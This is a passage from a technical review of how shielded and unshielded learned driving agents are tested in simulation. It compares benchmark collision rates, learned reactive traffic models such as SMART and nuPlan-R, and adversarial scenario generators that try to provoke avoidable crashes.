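| Lane check only | 75.8% / 1.9% | 54.6% / 4.6% | 71.2% / 2.4% |
| Intersection check only | 43.3% / 4.5% | 30.4% / 4.9% | 51.7% / 2.4% |
| Both checks | 29.9% / 0.0% | 25.3% / 0.0% | 28.8% / 0.0% |

Only the full shield prevented every collision that the ego vehicle would have caused, but agents using it failed to reach the goal in more than 70 per cent of episodes. The lane check alone increased the share of episodes that reached the goal at two of the three sites, so the intersection check seems to cause most of the drop under the full shield. The team attributes the drop to conservative settings and expects that adding more traffic rules would help.

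The shielded agents' failure to finish most trips probably does not explain the whole drop in collisions. The team held back about 1,450 scenarios, 30 per cent of the total, for testing. The fully shielded agents completed roughly 400 of these trips without causing a collision, while the unshielded agents completed about 860 and caused about 69 collisions. At the unshielded agents' rate per completed trip, 400 trips would have come with about 32 collisions. But the shielded agents probably completed the easier trips, so this comparison overstates the shield's benefit.

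The team also made several exclusions:

- It removed scenarios that did not start in an invariably safe state.
- It removed scenarios in which another vehicle appeared close to the ego vehicle during the first 0.4 seconds.
- It left out pedestrians and cyclists.
- It left out a fourth site because the shielded agent mostly stopped at the intersection there and could not reach its goal.
- It did not count collisions that other vehicles caused.

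The last exclusion matters for such a cautious agent, and the study does not report how many collisions it removed.

### Years between incidents

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report a simulation result on a very different scale. Their agent averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving, or more than 3 million kilometres, between incidents, which Sisask and colleagues describe as collisions or departures from the road. That works out to an average speed of about 20 km/h, which suggests dense city traffic.

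The agent has no formal shield. It learned by self-play in Gigaflow, Apple's simulator, with copies of one policy driving all the vehicles. Collisions were one of several things the reward penalised. Each copy had its own driving style, and a few would drive against the flow of traffic.

Like the unshielded driving model that Feng and colleagues tested, such an agent would almost certainly finish a few hours of similar driving without an incident.

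The same Apple agent had 15 collisions in nuPlan's 1,118 scenarios, which total less than five hours. The team examined each collision and found that nine were unavoidable because of sensor noise or invalid starting positions. Four involved replayed pedestrians walking into the car, and the last two happened when other road users ignored traffic lights.

In another benchmark, Waymax, the agent had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios. In 42 per cent of those collisions, the vehicles were already colliding when the scenario started. The team judged that its agent was at fault and could have avoided the crash in only five cases. Restarting can therefore add false crashes to the count as well as hide real ones.

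These results do not show that the agent would drive for 17.5 years without an incident on real roads. In the long test, the other drivers were versions of the policy itself, so the agent had extensive practice with their behaviour.

Runs of shielded agents often last less than a minute, but much longer tests are feasible. Gigaflow can simulate a million kilometres for less than $5, although adding a shield would slow it down. At the average solving time in Kochdumper and colleagues' driving experiment, one computer could in one day check about nine days of driving without a reset. That would be long enough to see whether the agent gets stuck or gradually drifts into positions where its shield has no safe action.

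## Tests in which other vehicles react like human drivers

In Apple's 17.5-year simulation, the other drivers react to the ego vehicle, but they are copies of the policy under test. Researchers can make the traffic more like human traffic by training a model on recordings of real drivers and using it to control the other vehicles. Nobody seems to have published a test of a formally shielded learned agent in such traffic. Most of the evidence comes from planners without a verified shield, whose scores can change by more than ten points when only the traffic changes.

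### How a traffic model learns from recordings

In *When Planners Meet Reality*, Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025) added a learned traffic model called SMART to the nuPlan simulator. SMART works much like a language model, but predicts short movements instead of words.

1. The model has a vocabulary of 1,024 standard movements, each lasting half a second.
2. In training, it sees a map and one second of recorded traffic, and learns to predict the movements that each vehicle made over the next eight seconds.
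3. In a test, it looks at the last second of simulated traffic, including what the ego vehicle has just done, and gives each possible next movement a probability.
4. The simulator carries out one movement per vehicle, and the model predicts again half a second later.

A formula-driven car in nuPlan reacts only to the car ahead in its lane, whereas SMART takes account of all nearby traffic. SMART can also learn hesitation and slow reactions from the recorded drivers.

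Small errors can build up when the model continues from its own earlier movements. Hagedorn and colleagues altered some of the recorded movements during training so that the model learned to recover. *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) includes a second stage of closed-loop training, in which the model is trained on traffic it has generated.

Hagedorn and colleagues always have the simulator choose the most probable movement for each vehicle, which makes their tests repeatable but leaves out many of the unlikely reactions that a shield is supposed to handle. For example, if the ego vehicle cuts in and the model gives the driver behind a 60 per cent chance of braking gently, 30 per cent of holding speed and 10 per cent of braking hard, that driver will brake gently every time. They suggest less predictable traffic as a next step.

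### How researchers score realism

*The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (2023) introduced a widely used test of realism. A traffic model receives one second of recorded traffic and produces 32 possible continuations of eight seconds each, as *UniMM* (2025) describes. The score estimates how likely the real drivers' behaviour was, based on those continuations. For example, if a real car slowed down, the model scores well if the car also slows down in most of the 32 continuations.

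The overall score, from 0 to 1, combines measures of how vehicles move, how they interact and whether they stay on the road. Hagedorn and colleagues compare SMART with the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), nuPlan's default for reactive traffic.

| Traffic | Overall | Movement | Interaction | Road and map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| SMART | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.86 |

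SUMO's scripted traffic scores 0.653 overall, according to *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025).

SMART's biggest advantage over the IDM is in keeping vehicles on the road. Its advantage in interaction, which matters more for a collision test, is much smaller. The score also measures little of how well a model reproduces rare behaviour. If one driver in a thousand reacts to a merging car by braking to a halt, that reaction will usually be missing from both the recording and the 32 continuations, so never producing it barely lowers a model's score.

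### nuPlan-R

*nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replaces the formulas that control nuPlan's cars with a diffusion model. In training, the model receives recorded paths with random noise added and learns to predict the noise. To simulate traffic, it starts with the vehicles' known past positions and very noisy future ones, then removes the noise until plausible paths remain. Each position has its own noise level, so the simulator can insert the ego vehicle's latest movement as a known value while the other cars' future positions are still noisy, and the other cars' paths adapt to that movement. The planner and the traffic both update ten times a second.

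Only some vehicles react. The simulator ranks each vehicle by an interaction score:

I = w_d × exp(−d/d₀) + w_v × |v_rel| / max|v_rel| + w_h × (1 − |cos Δθ|)

Here d is the vehicle's distance from the ego vehicle, d₀ is a distance threshold, v_rel is the relative velocity, Δθ is the difference in heading, and the three w values are weights. The k vehicles with the highest scores react, and the rest replay their recorded paths.

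The heading term gives a high score to a car crossing the ego vehicle's path, but a car following at the same speed gets nothing from the second or third term, so its score depends only on its distance. If it does not rank in the top k, it cannot brake for the ego vehicle, and the false rear-end crashes seen in log replay can occur again. Peng and colleagues do not give k or the weights, so it is hard to say how often this happens.

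The planners ran on two sets of scenarios covering the same 14 types of situation. Test14-Random is a random sample. To build Test14-Hard, its creators ran the PDM-Closed planner on 100 candidates of each type and kept the 20 with the lowest scores. The table gives nuPlan's closed-loop score out of 100, which combines safety, progress and comfort.

| Driver of the ego vehicle | Random, IDM traffic | Random, learned traffic | Hard, IDM traffic | Hard, learned traffic |
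|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, as recorded | 75.86 | 94.25 | 68.80 | 85.85 |
| PDM-Closed (rule-based) | 91.64 | 90.62 | 75.19 | 67.33 |
| IDM (rule-based) | 72.42 | 70.75 | 62.26 | 57.49 |
| PlanTF (learned) | 78.86 | 84.98 | 60.34 | 73.41 |
| Diffusion-Planner (learned) | 83.21 | 88.46 | 68.83 | 75.70 |

The first row gives scores for the same recorded path in both kinds of traffic, so the traffic must account for the whole 18-point difference on the random set. Much of the human driver's apparent failure therefore came from the formula-driven cars. Peng and colleagues illustrate a junction where one of these cars keeps to the centre of its lane and overlaps the ego vehicle's path, whereas the learned car moves slightly aside.

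PDM-Closed loses almost 8 points on the hard set, while PlanTF gains 13. Peng and colleagues conclude that rule-based planners had benefited from simple traffic, and that learned planners interact better than their old scores indicated. Most of the learned planners they tested fit this pattern, but RasterModel loses one or two points on each set.

### A second traffic model gives different results

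Hagedorn and colleagues ran a similar comparison with SMART. In learned traffic, the recorded human path's score fell from 80 to 76 on a general test set called Val14 and from 69 to 64 on Test14-Hard. The table shows how scores on Test14-Hard changed when each team replaced IDM traffic with learned traffic.

| Driver of the ego vehicle | Change in nuPlan-R | Change with SMART |
|---|---|---|
| Human, as recorded | +17 | −5 |
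| PDM-Closed | −8 | −2 |
| IDM | −5 | −7 |
| PlanTF | +13 | −1 |
| Diffusion-Planner | +7 | −5 |

The two teams' scores in IDM traffic differ by about a point at most, so the disagreement very probably comes from the learned traffic.

A recorded path stays the same whatever the simulated cars do, so if one reaches an intersection a second earlier than the real car did, the recorded driver still pulls out in front of it. The human row therefore mainly measures how closely the traffic repeats the recording, so a low score does not prove that the traffic is unrealistic.

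nuPlan-R's traffic may stay close to the recording. On its random set, the human path, PlanTF and Diffusion-Planner score 94, 85 and 88. In fully replayed traffic on Val14, their scores are 94, 85 and 90, according to the table that Hagedorn and colleagues compiled. The test sets differ, but the match suggests that nuPlan-R may have more in common with log replay than its reactive vehicles would imply. That would also help planners trained to imitate human drivers, because gaps would open where the human driver had found them.

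*Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) trained agents in replayed traffic, reactive traffic and an even mixture of the two, and the mixture gave the most robust results. Reactive traffic generally led to fewer collisions. However, when agents replanned every half second, those trained with replayed traffic did better between four and six seconds into a run, perhaps because the replayed cars kept the scene stable. If a shield is tested in mixed traffic, though, the test doesn't cover how the replayed cars would react.

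The scoring may also favour planners that imitate the recorded human driver. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) finds that some measures penalise departures from the human recording, however good the driving. This bias already exists in IDM traffic. It grows as the traffic becomes more reactive, because the recorded path becomes harder to follow.

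In both studies, PDM-Closed scores lower in learned traffic than in IDM traffic. This is the more relevant result for shielding because PDM-Closed checks its plans before it drives.

### What the scores say about collisions

None of the planners in either study has a formally verified shield, and the nearest analogue is PDM-Closed. According to *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, it generates 15 plans, assumes that every other vehicle will hold its velocity for four seconds, scores each plan and carries out the best one. A shield with set-based prediction would also allow for other drivers braking or accelerating.

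A planner's collision rate cannot be worked out from a composite score such as nuPlan's. Leaving the road reduces a scenario's score to zero, just as an at-fault collision with another road user does. Otherwise, the score depends on matters such as progress, comfort and time to collision. A planner that crashes in a fifth of scenarios and drives perfectly in the rest gets the same overall score, 80, as one that never crashes but drives slowly or jerkily enough to score 80 in every scenario.

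Peng and colleagues also report how often a planner avoids a score of zero, and how often it scores above 0.5 on every core measure. These are the results for the hard set in learned traffic:

| Driver of the ego vehicle | Average score | Scenarios scored zero | Above 0.5 on every core measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, as recorded | 85.85 | 8.5% | 78.7% |
| PDM-Closed | 67.33 | 19.1% | 46.7% |
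| PlanTF | 73.41 | 20.6% | 67.3% |
| Diffusion-Planner | 75.70 | 15.8% | 64.7% |

PlanTF scores six points higher than PDM-Closed on average, but it also scores zero in about four more scenarios. That difference is small, so neither planner is clearly less prone to serious failure. PlanTF's higher average comes from the scenarios in which both planners score above zero.

The share of scenarios scored zero is an upper limit on the rate of at-fault collisions with other road users. For PDM-Closed, that limit is 19.1 per cent, but the true rate could be much lower because driving off the road, driving the wrong way and making very little progress also score zero. The human path scores zero in 8.5 per cent of scenarios, although the recorded drivers presumably crashed or left the road far less often. Some of the planners' zeros may be misleading in the same way.

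Hagedorn and colleagues report the change in each part of the score on Val14's 1,090 scenarios, which comes closer to a collision count. PDM-Closed's collision score fell by 0.26 points when SMART replaced the IDM, equivalent to about three more at-fault collisions. PlanTF's fell by 3.89 points, or about 42 more collisions, and the IDM planner's rose by the same amount. Most of PDM-Closed's lost points came from slower progress.

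Human-like traffic barely changed how often PDM-Closed caused a crash, which is encouraging for planners that check actions before taking them. But PDM-Closed never changes lanes, so the result mostly applies to following a lane and crossing intersections.

Lane changes in dense traffic were harder. Hagedorn and colleagues tested CaRL, a planner trained by reinforcement learning in IDM traffic, on ten crowded scenarios that required a lane change. It scored 66 in IDM traffic and 29 in SMART traffic. In one illustrated run, CaRL suddenly changes lanes inside an intersection and causes a collision. The rule-based planners lost fewer points, partly because they avoided changing lanes. A cautious shield would probably do the same, and its collision count would then be a poor measure of how well the agent merges.

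### Errors in the learned traffic

Learned drivers can crash into each other or leave the road even when the ego vehicle does nothing to cause it. Peng and colleagues measured this in eight-second runs on the hard set, with Diffusion-Planner driving the ego vehicle.

| Traffic | Vehicles leaving the road | Collisions between other vehicles | Collisions with the ego vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed | 4.36% | 0.40% | 1.53% |
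| IDM | 0.0% | 0.17% | 2.33% |
| Diffusion model that does not update as it drives | 10.18% | 0.68% | 8.92% |
| nuPlan-R | 4.79% | 0.44% | 1.45% |

The replayed row roughly shows the measurement error. Real drivers did not crash that often, so most of those events probably come from errors in the map or in the recorded positions and sizes of vehicles. nuPlan-R's traffic is only slightly worse than the recordings. It also collides with the ego vehicle less often than IDM traffic does, so more realistic traffic is not necessarily more dangerous.

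These error rates are still high for a test of a shield. Having no collisions in 2,000 scenarios would indicate that a shielded agent's collision rate is below 0.15 per cent, but the simulated traffic's own collision rate is about three times that. If two simulated cars collide just ahead of the ego vehicle, it may be unable to avoid them.

A vehicle controlled by a learned model may also brake or swerve harder than a real one could. Peng and colleagues smooth the reactive vehicles' paths to make their motion more plausible, but a shield's proof needs a firm limit on their acceleration. If a simulated car brakes at 15 m/s² and the shielded agent hits it, the crash is stronger evidence of a flaw in the traffic model than in the shield. Researchers could record every surrounding vehicle's acceleration and report separately the collisions in which all of them stayed within the shield's assumed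 limits. Such a collision would point to a fault in the shield or in one of its other assumptions.

Some tests with reactive vehicles still replay the recorded movements of pedestrians and cyclists. *Towards learning-based planning* explains that nuPlan's developers chose not to make them reactive because their behaviour is often uncooperative and hard to model. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* also replays them. A zero-collision result in "reactive" traffic may therefore give no information about how a person on foot would respond to the car.

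### Evidence that the traffic matters less

*NAVSIM* (2024) checked whether its four-second test predicts closed-loop driving by comparing its scores with closed-loop scores in nuPlan for 37 rule-based and 114 learned planners on 396 scenarios. It made the comparison first with replayed cars and then with cars driven by the IDM formula. The correlation hardly changed, possibly because the two kinds of traffic are about equally hard to drive in.

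This is good evidence that a ranking of planners can stay the same when the traffic changes. It is weaker evidence about collision rates, because a correlation does not show whether all the scores rose or fell together. If every planner crashed twice as often in the new traffic, the ranking would not change, but a zero-collision claim might no longer hold. The comparison also covers only IDM cars. NAVSIM's developers list the lack of reactions as a limitation and recommend also using a closed-loop simulator such as CARLA.

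In a May 2026 comparison of eight planners by Wang and colleagues, NAVSIM's collision measure had a rank correlation of only 0.45 with the closed-loop driving score in Bench2Drive, compared with 0.90 for NAVSIM's overall score and 0.83 for its progress measure alone. The planner SafeDrive had the best collision score of the eight, at 99.5 out of 100, but ranked fifth in Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower ranking to SafeDrive's caution, since Bench2Drive penalises slow driving and running out of time.

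The "reactivity gap" between replayed and reactive traffic affects test results in two ways. Replayed traffic penalizes aggressive driving too little, because other drivers never react to being cut off. It also rewards excessive caution, because a planner that avoids every gap between vehicles has no collisions, but may get stuck in reactive traffic. Shielded agents are particularly at risk of the second problem.

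The study does not show how much of the difference comes from the traffic, because Bench2Drive also has longer routes, different roads and simulated cameras, and allows a planner's errors to build up. Its cars' behavior is not learned from human drivers, and Peng and colleagues classify the benchmark as non-reactive. A cleaner test would keep the planner, scenarios and scoring fixed and change only the traffic, as the two nuPlan studies did.

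### Safety layers tested with learned traffic or people

*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* tests something close to a shielded learned policy in SMART traffic. Its hybrid planner uses PDM-Closed until all 15 of PDM-Closed's plans score zero. A policy trained by reinforcement learning then proposes its best few actions, and the planner simulates each for one second, assuming constant speeds, and chooses one. On 1,000 random scenarios, the hybrid scored 64 out of 100 and the learned policy alone scored 56. On 1,000 scenarios chosen for heavy interaction, they scored 54 and 49. The one-second check has no safety proof, and these are again composite scores, which drop to zero if the car fails to reach its goal.

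*Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026) uses a more formal safety layer based on control barrier functions, which measure how far a state is from danger and limit how fast that margin may shrink. This layer changes any action that would break the limit. All the vehicles are automated and follow learned policies, so they react to each other, but not as human drivers would.

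The team continued training its policies on a new map and tested them every 20 training rounds in eight simulated minutes of traffic. Policies trained and driven without a filter averaged 2.29 collisions per kilometre with one reward and 0.96 with another. With the filter on and a penalty for each correction, the policy itself became safer, and the share of its actions that the filter changed fell from 13.7 to 6.1 per cent. Traffic flow rose from 0.86 to 1.02 vehicles per second, so the policy had not become safer just by stopping. In the Munich studies, by contrast, agents trained with a shield often crashed once it was removed.

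Tests in which people control the other vehicles are rarer still. The ten participants in the highway study by Yan and colleagues drove the ego vehicle, not the cars around it. In *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions*, Leung, Schmerling and colleagues (2020) had a person control the other car. Their ego vehicle was X1, a full-size experimental car at Stanford. Its planner was not trained with reinforcement learning, but its safety layer worked much like a shield.

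X1 and a human-driven car started side by side and had to swap lanes within a short distance, as cars do where a motorway entrance and exit overlap. For safety, the human-driven car was simulated. A person steered it with a joystick while X1 drove on a real track at about 8 m/s and received the simulated car's exact position.

The safety layer used backward reachability, which starts from a collision and finds every state in which the other driver could force one, whatever the ego vehicle did. Set-based prediction, by contrast, works forwards and finds everywhere the other car could go. Backward reachability can permit closer driving because it accounts for the ego vehicle's reactions along the way. Leung and colleagues used about 70 hours of computing time to build a table that gives each state a value V, roughly the distance in metres that would remain between the cars if the human drove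 as dangerously as possible and X1 responded as well as possible. When V fell to 0.05 or less, the safety layer restricted X1's steering, braking and acceleration to keep V from falling further.

The person sometimes swerved carelessly into X1's path, and X1 avoided a collision by swerving or braking. Yet V fell below zero in all the cases studied, which should not happen under the theory. In one run, V dropped from about 0.5 to −0.3 within a few tenths of a second. At −0.3, the worst possible driver could have made the cars overlap by 30 centimetres.

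Leung and colleagues traced the problem mainly to X1's steering. The table assumed that the wheels could turn instantly, but they took about two seconds to turn from one extreme to the other. A collision count would have recorded these runs as successes, even though the guarantee had failed. Starting to intervene at a V above 0.5 might have left enough time to steer, but would have prevented X1 from changing lanes in normal conditions.

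The team also tested X1 against a one-tenth-scale radio-controlled car driven by a person, which X1 had to track with its own laser sensors. At about 4 m/s, X1 again avoided the other car in the runs the team describes as successful, and V again dipped briefly below zero. The team calls these results preliminary.

Leung and colleagues compare measures of safety and efficiency, not collision rates over a stated number of runs, so their results do not bound how often X1 would crash. The drivers were also deliberately careless, so the trials are better evidence of how a safety layer handles a sudden swerve than of how ordinary drivers respond to a car that brakes or swerves unexpectedly.

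## Tests in which other vehicles try to cause a crash

The people who swerved at Stanford's X1 were careless, but they were not looking for its weak points. In adversarial testing, a program does exactly that. It controls one or more of the other vehicles and works in a loop:

1. Choose where the other vehicles start, how fast they travel and what they do.
2. Run the agent through that scenario.
3. Score how close it came to a crash, for example by the smallest gap between the cars.
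4. Use the scores so far to choose the next scenario, and repeat.

The program uses each near miss to choose which scenarios to try next, so it can find a rare failure in far fewer runs than random sampling would need. The drawback is that these scenarios are no longer a sample of ordinary traffic.

### Two ways to search

One method describes the scenario with a short list of numbers and optimises them. *D4+* (Ortiz Barbosa, Burbano and colleagues, 2025) puts four cars in a line on a straight road in CARLA. The attacker drives the front car, and adaptive cruise control drives the other three. The attacker tries to make the cars behind it hit each other while staying out of the crash itself. The numbers are the attacker's throttle or brake settings, one every six seconds, and the program fills in the rest.

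The team compared two optimisers. Bayesian optimisation builds a statistical model of the score from the runs so far, then tries the settings that look most promising under that model. The cross-entropy method draws attacks from a probability distribution and repeatedly shifts the distribution towards those that came closest to working.

In the most successful attacks, which began from a standing start, the attacking car braked at once, accelerated fully after about six seconds so that the cars behind sped up too, and braked hard again at about twelve. The attacks worked best when the cruise controllers, which had no shield, kept gaps of 7 to 9 metres, and least well at 11 metres or more. At 25 m/s, the safe-distance formula from the 2020 Munich study requires a gap of at least 8 metres, so it would forbid a 7-metre gap.

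The other method uses reinforcement learning to train the attacker, rewarding it for putting the ego vehicle in danger. Unlike a fixed list of settings, a trained attacker can respond to the agent during the run, for instance by waiting until the agent starts to overtake.

### Crashes that nobody could avoid

An unrestricted attacker soon learns to ram the ego vehicle, which no driver can prevent. A crash is informative only if the attacker behaved plausibly and the agent could have avoided it.

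Corso, Du and colleagues encountered this problem early, in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019). Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure, and researchers had already used it on aircraft collision-avoidance systems. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applied it to a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. At each step, the search chooses how the pedestrians accelerate and how much noise to add to the car's sensors, and it loses more points the more unusual those choices are. A run without a crash loses another 10,000 points, plus 1,000 times the remaining distance between car and pedestrian. The crash that needs the least unusual behaviour therefore scores best.

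Corso and colleagues ran the plain version with two cars and two pedestrians. In all 25 failures it found, a pedestrian moved too close to a car, usually after the car had stopped. When the team added a reward for failures unlike the earlier ones, the resulting 25 included four that the car caused and six between the two cars.

In a separate test with one car and one pedestrian, the team counted a crash only if the car had broken the rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for a large enough part of the run. The car was blameless in most of the crashes counted without this condition, but it had responded improperly in all of those counted with it, usually for more than a quarter of the run. In one of these, sensor noise kept the car from stopping for the pedestrian. Under the rules, the car is at fault for that crash, although its driving formula may have responded correctly to the positions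 it received.

Other researchers have used the same rules to classify tests after running them. *Search-based Test-Case Generation by Monitoring Responsibility Safety Rules* (2020) includes scenarios that start with less than the safe distance, because a car that is not going too fast can still brake in time.

Newer work directly tests whether a crash could be avoided, which is a different question from who is to blame. *SaFeR* (Cui, Liang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often an attacker hits a car that follows its recorded path, then how often a learned planner, Diffusion Planner, copes when it drives that car. In Waymo's recorded scenes, the most aggressive attacker hit the recorded car in 91.5 per cent of scenarios, and the planner coped with only 32.4 per cent. With *SaFeR*'s own attacker, the figures were 76.1 and 86.5 per cent. That attacker considers the 20 movements that a model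 of human driving rates as most likely, and picks the one that brings it closest to the ego vehicle while a second network still judges escape possible.

Cui and colleagues' test does not quite support their conclusion that most of the aggressive attacker's crashes were unavoidable. If the planner escapes, the crash was avoidable, but its failure does not prove the crash unavoidable, because a better driver might still have escaped. Diffusion Planner also helped generate the data for the network that judges escapes, which may have favoured their own attacker.

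In *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked whether each attack was avoidable, independently of the planner under test. They froze the attacker's path and tested whether the ego vehicle could still escape if it began to respond 0.6 seconds after the attack started, either by following a computed path or by braking in its lane at up to 8 m/s². They then ran planners on avoidable attacks and on the same scenes without the attack. Two learned planners failed 5 to 15 percentage points more often under attack. A reactive planner failed in 8 per cent of the attacked scenes and 1 per cent of the originals. So avoidable attacks expose real weaknesses, at least in planners without a shield.

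An avoidable attack may also be easy to avoid. When the attack was a car braking ahead, half of the valid scenarios required braking of 0.5 m/s² or less, which a passenger would barely notice. When the team asked for harsher attacks, the median required braking rose to 2.0 m/s², but the number of valid scenarios fell from 73 to 64 out of 100 because harder attacks are closer to being unavoidable.

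### One cut-in, three kinds of crash

For a shielded agent, it also matters whether the attacker stayed within the limits that the shield's proof assumes. A cut-in shows why.

The ego vehicle is travelling at 30 m/s when the attacker moves into its lane at a constant 20 m/s. The shield assumes that no vehicle cuts in less than 20 metres ahead at this speed difference. Its fail-safe manoeuvre starts after 0.4 seconds and brakes at 4 m/s². The gap shrinks by 4 metres before braking starts and by 10² / (2 × 4) = 12.5 metres during braking, a total of 16.5 metres, so the manoeuvre avoids a collision whenever the assumption holds. The car can brake at 8 m/s², which would reduce the total to 10.25 metres.

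| Gap the attacker leaves | Shield's braking, 4 m/s² | Full braking, 8 m/s² | What a crash would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m | 8.5 m to spare | 14.75 m to spare | The proof or the code is wrong |
| 15 m | Impact at 3.5 m/s | 4.75 m to spare | The assumption is too narrow, if drivers do this |
| 5 m | Impact at 9.6 m/s | Impact at 9.2 m/s | Nothing about the shield, as no braking could prevent it |

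A crash after the 25-metre cut-in would be the most serious result for the shield, because the theorem rules it out. It would mean that either the proof contains a mistake or the software does not do what the proof describes.

Such mistakes could easily be in parts that nobody has verified. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022), a small racing car switches to a fallback controller when a reachability check fails. This eliminated collisions for one of the driving controllers, but the paper notes that a proof would also have to cover the switch and the fallback.

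The 15-metre crash does not disprove the theorem. It counts against the shield only if real drivers cut in like this, which can only be checked with recordings of real traffic. If drivers do cut in this way, the shield's designers should lower the 20-metre figure and make the fail-safe manoeuvre brake harder.

Whether a crash is avoidable depends on reaction time. A person who takes one second to react and then brakes at 8 m/s² would need 16.25 metres, so they could not avoid a crash in the 15-metre cut-in. A test based on human reaction times would class this crash as unavoidable, but it should count as avoidable if the agent can respond in 0.4 seconds.

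Some avoidable crashes fit none of the rows because the attacker did something no ordinary driver would do, such as reversing along a motorway. These crashes are weak evidence about normal traffic, but Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues argue that they matter for security. Someone who finds a trick that works on one automated car can repeat it on every car with the same software.

### Dynasto

*Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026) combines both search methods and builds a validity rule into the attacker's reward. Its tests place the agent and one attacker on a two-lane road in highway-env.

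The attacker is a small neural network that chooses from the same five actions as the agent. It earns a small reward for each step it spends closer to the agent than the safe distance, earns 30 points for a valid crash, and loses points for an invalid one. A crash is invalid if the attacker cut in or braked with less than the safe distance to the agent, or accelerated into it from behind. After training, a genetic algorithm varies the starting positions, lanes, headings and speeds. It replays the attacker's successful action sequences from these new starts, while the agent responds live.

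The safe distance between cars in the same lane is:

d = (v_f² − v_l²) / (2 × 5) + 0.2 v_f + 5

v_f is the follower's speed and v_l is the leader's, as in the Munich formula. Both cars brake at 5 m/s², the follower reacts in 0.2 seconds, and 5 metres must remain between them at the end.

The tested agents were two learned policies without shields. Both had trained for only 8,000 steps to drive fast, keep right and avoid collisions, one with a single standard car and the other with four of highway-env's "defensive" cars.

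With a budget of 4,000 test runs, the full method found about 200 distinct valid failures per agent, which the team grouped into about 12 patterns. According to the paper's summary, this was 60 to 70 per cent more than the trained attacker found alone. The paper does not report how many crashes the rule excluded, so the share that remained is unknown.

The patterns are ordinary driving errors. The agent changes lanes into the car beside it, fails to brake for a slowing car, or cuts in so closely that the car behind hits it. Under nuPlan's at-fault rule, the agent would usually not be at fault in the last case, because another vehicle hit its rear. Humeniuk and colleagues count it as the agent's failure as long as the attacker did not speed up, which seems the better judgement.

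However, the safe-distance rule would be a poor filter for testing a shield. In the cut-in example, with the ego vehicle at 30 m/s and the attacker at 20 m/s, the rule requires 50 + 6 + 5 = 61 metres because it allows for the attacker braking to a halt straight after cutting in. It would discard all three cut-ins as the attacker's fault, including the one at 25 metres, where a crash would refute the shield's proof. A test of a shield should filter crashes by the shield's own assumptions, and then separately by what drivers do.

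The rule may be too lenient towards the attacker when both vehicles travel at the same speed. At 25 m/s, it lets the attacker cut in 10 metres ahead and brake, on the assumption that the agent reacts within 0.2 seconds. Agents in highway-env make one decision a second by default. If the team kept that setting, the agent may have had no chance to avoid some of the crashes counted as valid failures.

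### The 2025 CARLA benchmark

In *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran two kinds of test in CARLA, and the results are easy to mix up.

The first test used eight designed situations, such as a car running a red light or an object crossing the road, each on four routes. The other road user started a pre-set manoeuvre when the ego vehicle came within a certain distance. Three agents drove these routes, each named after the learning algorithm that trained it. TD3 collided in 75 per cent of cases on average, SAC in 63 per cent and PPO in 25 per cent.

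The benchmark does not check whether collisions could be avoided, but its results give a rough indication. In each of the eight situations, at least one of the three agents had no collisions on any route. PPO, for instance, had none in six situations but crashed every time in the other two, lane changing and passing, where SAC never crashed. The collisions were therefore probably avoidable, although the pre-set manoeuvres may have unfolded differently for each agent.

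The second test used 70 scenarios in one simulated town and 80 in another. Either PPO or Autopilot, CARLA's built-in rule-based driver, drove the ego vehicle. Autopilot first controlled the surrounding vehicles, and then a trained attacker did. The attacker was rewarded for reaching a point where its path would conflict with the ego vehicle's, without hitting other road users on the way.

| Ego vehicle | Surrounding traffic | Collisions, Town02 | Collisions, Town05 |
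|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | Ordinary | 1% | 0% |
| Autopilot | Attacking | 17% | 21% |
| PPO | Ordinary | 34% | 11% |
| PPO | Attacking | 81% | 59% |

In Town05, Autopilot had no crashes in 80 ordinary scenarios but about 17 in 80 with an attacker. Some of those 17 may have been unavoidable, but nobody checked. PPO drove poorly even without an attacker. TD3 was not in this test, so its 75 per cent cannot be compared with Autopilot's near-perfect record in ordinary traffic.

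Generated attacks can also make real cars respond poorly. *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a closed-road trial that recreated two generated scenarios 15 times each. The car reacted too late to a pedestrian stepping out from behind an obstacle in 11 runs, and did not change its path for an accelerating scooter in 9. These failures were not necessarily collisions, and the car's identity is confidential.

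### Attacks on agents with a working shield

None of the crash rates so far in this section can be assumed to apply to shielded agents. Many of the failures Dynasto found, such as changing lane into an occupied space, are actions that a shield is meant to block. A shielded agent might avoid crashing in most of these attacks, or different attacks might make it crash.

Nobody seems to have published a test in which an optimiser or a trained attacker tries to crash a learned driving agent with a formally verified shield. The closest is probably the highway study by Yan and colleagues, in which other cars made forced lane changes at random but did not search for weaknesses. The full method crashed far less often than the simple shield, so most of the simple shield's crashes were probably avoidable.

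Like Alshiekh and colleagues, Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (2023) compute their shields by solving a game. In their game, the other driver tries to cause a crash. Their paper, *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*, explains how the shields handle information that arrives late. *Towards Responsible AI* later described the same CARLA shields.

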